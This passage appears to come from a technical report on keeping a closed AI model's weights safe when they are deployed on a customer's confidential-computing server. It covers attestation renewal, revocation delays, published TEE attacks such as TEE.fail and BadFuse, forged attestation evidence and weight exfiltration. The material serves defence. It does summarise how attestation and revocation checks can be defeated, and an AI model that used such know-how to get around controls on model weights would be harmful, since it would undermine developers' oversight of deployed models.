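The developer of a closed model, unlike the publisher of an open-weight one, can withdraw its approval from a host. It needs this power because an approval is based on the host's condition on the day of the check. The bank's server may qualify in January but not in June, even if nobody at the bank has done anything wrong.

### Why approvals go out of date

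Firmware updates are probably the most common reason to renew a host's approval, since even a security fix changes the configuration that was tested. If the developer approves only the old version, its broker will reject updated hosts. If it accepts both versions indefinitely, an attacker can keep using the flawed one. The developer therefore has to test the new version, accept both for a few weeks and then raise the minimum accepted version.

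A minimum version helps only if the verifier can determine which version the host really has. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a failure to verify this in a WhatsApp feature that processes messages inside AMD and NVIDIA TEEs. The app accepted the firmware's self-reported patch level, so an attacker who controlled old firmware could claim to have the latest. Meta now reads the patch level from AMD's signed certificate, and the app rejects anything below a set minimum.

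People also find flaws in software that hasn't changed. In the same audit, Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them severe. One was that the protected machine loaded some settings after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have run extra code without changing the hash. Meta fixed this before launch. If a developer discovered such a flaw in an image it had already approved, every host running it would still pass attestation until the developer removed the image's measurement from its manifest.

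Certificates expire on a known date, so the developer can plan for that, but keys can change before then. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that a processor's attestation key changes with every update to its trusted firmware. A developer that listed approved machines by their keys would have to register each one again after an update. Sakurai therefore identifies machines by the chip identifier, which stays the same.

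Attestation doesn't reveal a change of owner or address. If the bank sells the server to a dealer, the server will produce the same genuine evidence for the new owner. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that manages a machine gives it a certificate and has to revoke it when it sells or retires the machine, so a developer that relies on the bank for this depends on the bank remembering to revoke the certificate.

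### Renewable authorisation

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) deals with these changes by making the host's authorisation temporary. A host that doesn't renew it within a period the parties set must stop serving and wipe its key.

A renewal can follow the same steps as the first key release, except that the broker checks the evidence against its current manifest and revocation data, which may have changed since launch. Each renewal also needs a new challenge. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation reports originally contained no fresh value from the user's app, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have replayed its report indefinitely.

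Siddique adds, in his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that the people deploying WCM have to connect it to a suitable time source and to the serving loop, the part of the program that answers requests. Without the connection to the serving loop, the model could keep answering after its authorisation had run out. The time source has to be a clock that the host can't change. The bank controls the server's clock, so if the guest relied on it, the bank could set it back an hour every hour and the authorisation would never expire.

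Wiping the key is harder to confirm, as Siddique's warning about Python suggested. When the authorisation lapses, the program can change a label from "active" to "expired" and refuse further requests, but the key stays in memory until something overwrites it, and Python may have made copies that the program can't find. Wiping the key also doesn't remove the weights, because the guest already decrypted them when it loaded the model.

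It is safer for the guest to shut down the whole virtual machine and have the GPU reset. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the keys protecting the virtual machine's and GPU's memory disappear at that point, which should make anything left behind unreadable. The broker can't observe the shutdown, because a host that has shut down looks the same to it as one that the bank has cut off from the network. The developer should therefore test the shutdown on its own copy of the server by letting an authorisation run out and then searching the memory for a test key.

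### How long a revoked host can keep running

Suppose the developer's broker downloads NVIDIA's revocation data every 24 hours, and each authorisation lasts six hours. The worst case goes like this:

- On Monday at 12:00, the broker downloads the data. A moment later, NVIDIA revokes the certificate of a GPU in the bank's server.
- On Tuesday at 11:59, the guest renews its authorisation. The broker's copy still shows the certificate as valid, so the guest gets another six hours.
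- On Tuesday at 12:00, the broker downloads the new data and will refuse the next renewal.
- On Tuesday at 17:59, the authorisation runs out and the model stops.

If C is the time between downloads and R is the length of an authorisation, the longest delay is:

T = C + R = 24 + 6 = 30 hours

If NVIDIA revokes the certificate at a random moment, the average delay is 15 hours, half the maximum of 30. Neither figure includes the time before the revocation. Sakurai notes that someone first has to report the compromise to the chip vendor, which may take a while to act. If reporting and revocation took five days, the host could run for up to 150 hours after the compromise was discovered, in addition to the unknown time the attacker had been there before.

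The developer can avoid most of this delay by keeping its own list of revoked hosts at the broker. It can add the bank's server as soon as it suspects a problem, and the server's authorisation then expires within six hours, whatever NVIDIA does.

A short authorisation is more likely to expire while the broker is down. The last column below assumes that hosts renew only when their authorisation is about to expire, and that renewal times are evenly spread.

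| Revocation data updated | Authorisation lasts | Longest delay | Hosts that stop in a two-hour broker outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 6 hours | 174 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Every 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 1 in 12 |
| Every 24 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Every 24 hours | 1 hour | 25 hours | All |
| Every hour | 6 hours | 7 hours | 1 in 3 |
| At once, on the developer's own list | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 in 3 |

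Cutting the authorisation from six hours to one shortens the revocation delay by only five hours and stops every host during the outage. Downloading the revocation data every hour shortens the delay by 23 hours, so the developer should do that first. Its broker will then depend more on NVIDIA's service, because an outage of more than an hour at NVIDIA would leave the broker with data past its age limit.

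A guest can also renew early. If it renews every hour but each authorisation lasts six, it has at least five hours left when an outage begins, so a two-hour outage doesn't stop it. If the developer revokes an honest host, the host learns this within the hour. A dishonest host could block the refusal and keep the model running for the rest of the six hours, so early renewal doesn't shorten the worst case. It also doesn't help a server that restarts during an outage, because the guest has to get the model key again.

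A site with no outside connection can't renew over the network. The developer could send somebody once a month with a new authorisation and new revocation data, but a host revoked the day after a visit could run for almost another month, and a missed visit would stop the service. The developer could instead install a broker inside the site. The host could then renew every six hours, but the broker's revocation data would still be up to a month old, and the building's owner could attack the broker as well as the host. A developer might accept these delays for the mid-value commercial model, but a month is far too long for the model with dangerous cyber capability.

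### Who may restart the service

If the model stops overnight, the bank's engineers need to know whether they can fix it themselves. NVIDIA lists the main failures and the component that should report each one, but doesn't say who should restore the service. The table lists who is responsible for the example host, where the developer runs the verifier and the broker. It also adds revocation by a vendor and the sale or move of a server to NVIDIA's list.

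| What happened | Which component reports it | Does the service stop? | Who may restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch setting is missing, such as the approved image or GPU assignment | Launch software | Model doesn't start | Bank, by correcting the setting |
| Firmware, guest image or policy doesn't match | Guest's attestation program and verifier | At start-up or the next renewal | Bank, by returning to an approved version; developer, by approving the new one |
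| GPU is not in confidential mode | GPU drivers, management tools or verifier | Model doesn't start | Bank, by turning the mode on and repeating the check |
| Certificates, reference values or revocation data are missing or out of date | Verifier and reference-value service | At start-up or the next renewal | Developer, by updating the data |
| Key service is unreachable | Key broker | When the authorisation runs out, or at any restart | Developer, or the bank if its own network is at fault |
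| Developer disables the model key | Key broker | When the authorisation runs out, or at any restart | Developer only |
| Someone tries a blocked login or debugging tool | Guest or launch policy | No | Nobody has to; the developer may want an explanation |
| Vendor revokes a chip's certificate | Verifier | At the next renewal after the broker has the new data | Developer, once the bank has replaced the chip |
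| Bank sells or moves the server | None; the bank or an inspector has to tell the developer | Only after the developer acts | Developer, after a new inspection |

The bank may return the host to an approved state, but only the developer may change what counts as approved. The bank can't always restore the host, because NVIDIA doesn't support some firmware downgrades.

The developer's staff will sometimes want to make an exception, such as accepting old revocation data until morning during an outage so that a hospital can keep working. An attacker could cause the outage to get that exception. The developer should decide beforehand which exceptions it allows and for how long, and require two people to approve each one.

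### Published attacks on processor TEEs

Revocation depends on somebody noticing that a host is compromised. Since the end of 2024, researchers have published several attacks that expose secrets in a processor's TEE:

- BadRAM (December 2024) affects AMD's SEV-SNP and requires physical access to the server.
- WireTap (October 2025) affects SGX, Intel's older TEE, on servers with DDR4 memory and requires physical access.
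- Battering RAM (autumn 2025) affects SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory and requires physical access.
- TEE.fail (October 2025) affects Intel's TDX and AMD's newest SEV-SNP on servers with the more recent DDR5 memory, and requires physical access.
- BadFuse (May 2026) affects EPYC Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, and requires only software.

A leading academic security conference accepted BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, according to the references in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology.

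TEE.fail matters most for the example host, because its EPYC 9555 processors belong to the newest generation that the researchers attacked. It also undermines GPU attestation, which depends on the processor's TEE. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers could use stolen processor keys to run AI workloads with no TEE protection. The broker may then release the model key to a program that the attacker can read, even if the GPU is genuine and in the right mode.

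AMD released firmware updates against BadRAM. But SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both responded to the three attacks of autumn 2025 by saying that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail with a microcode update, and AMD plans no firmware updates. Sakurai thinks that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. A server the bank buys now will probably stay vulnerable for its whole working life.

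It is unclear how NVIDIA replied. NVIDIA claims to resist basic physical attacks, including those on the memory connection, but Nertney and Mandakolathur leave protection of the guest's data in the server's main memory to the processor vendors, who exclude physical attacks. A developer that read only NVIDIA's paper could easily think that the whole host resisted basic physical attacks. The security claim for the mid-value commercial model covered someone recording traffic on the memory connection. The developer can no longer honestly make that part of the claim for the bank's server based on the hardware alone.

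It is also unclear whether Intel or AMD revoked any certificates because of these attacks. According to the forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged evidence with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A vendor can revoke the certificate of a chip it knows is compromised. But the weakness is in every processor of that type, and revoking all their certificates would cut off honest customers.

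BadFuse is a software attack, so guards and locked rooms don't stop it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which describes the attack, shows that an attacker can obtain the root secret behind a Milan processor's attestation keys and could use it to make an outdated machine look fully updated. Requiring a minimum firmware version therefore gives little protection. The paper claims this only for Milan, which the example host doesn't use. But NVIDIA's hardware list for Kubernetes includes Milan, and a developer with a valuable model should probably leave Milan off its own list.

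### Stolen keys and copied weights

The broker can't tell an authorised key from a stolen one, as Help Net Security notes, because a signature check gives the same result whether the chip signed the evidence or a thief signed it with a copy of the private key. The verifier runs this check using the evidence, the signature and the public key from the chip's certificate. The thief can also write the expected measurements into the evidence.

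The developer has to look for clues elsewhere. Its broker might receive requests for the same chip from two different networks, or requests for twelve copies of the model from a server with only eight GPUs. These would expose a careless thief, but a bank that forged evidence about its own server could send the usual number of requests from the usual address, and the broker's records would look normal.

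Revoking a host's approval does not affect weights that have already been copied off it. At one gigabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes, so even hourly renewals could come too late. The developer is then in the same position as the publisher of an open-weight model, who "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification," as Microsoft and NVIDIA put it in the paper described by Help Net Security.

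After a theft, revocation can still keep the next version of the model from the thief. It works better if the developer encrypts each customer's copy with a different key. If all customers shared one key, a key leaked from one customer would also decrypt every other customer's files. Replacing the key at the broker would protect new files but not those already copied.

### Measures that make up for weak hardware

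If the hardware can't resist someone with physical access, the developer has to limit who gets that access. A written standard for the site is a good start. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from a US government catalogue to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible, and an organisation should be able to introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. The developer could require some of the controls before the first key release and the rest within a year.

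These controls would protect the weights from a dishonest employee of the bank, but the bank's managers could switch them off. The developer can deal with this by having an independent data-centre company hold the server in a locked cabinet that the bank can't open alone. The bank would then give up some of the control that made it want its own server.

Seals and sensors that show when someone has opened a server help detect tampering between inspections. They are easier to get than tamper-proof server enclosures and tamper-proof chip features, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among the problems that still need research. With yearly inspections, a seal could have been broken for almost a year before the inspector finds it. A sensor that reports with each renewal would cut this delay to hours, provided that the host can't fake its signal.

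The list of approved chips, which prevents the use of keys stolen from other servers, is more reliable if outsiders can see it. A public log makes it harder for one insider to add a machine unnoticed. According to Trail of Bits, Meta had to add controls on which processors WhatsApp's system would trust, and now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs. Checking a chip's approval is also quick. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, comparing the chip identifier with the organisation's certificate added about five milliseconds to attestation, which is negligible when attestation happens every six hours.

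Such a certificate shows that an organisation once registered the chip and hasn't revoked it since, but not where the chip is today. Sakurai therefore goes too far in claiming that it lets a verifier confirm that a machine is in a secure environment. Sakurai's assumption that the attacker can't reach the organisation's machines is reasonable for a well-run cloud company. For the example host, however, the possible attacker is the bank, so a certificate signed by the bank would add nothing. The developer should issue the certificates itself, after its inspector has read the identifiers from the machines in the room.

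The chip makers offer similar ways to show who holds a machine. AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key ties a machine's evidence to one cloud company that has registered with AMD. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its machines, but only for Intel's TEEs. A developer could use either to release its model only to operators it has vetted. The developer would also need rules for retiring hardware, because a retired processor may still hold a working attestation key. The bank could return the processor to the supplier or destroy it in front of a witness, and the developer should remove it from the list before it leaves the building.

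Staff can report violations that sensors miss. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are relatively simple and have been tried in other fields, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They are considering states that hide the use of thousands of chips. Stealing a model from one server might take only two or three people, so fewer could report it. But a confidential contact at the developer costs little, and a technician told to open a sealed server may be the only person outside the plot who knows about it.
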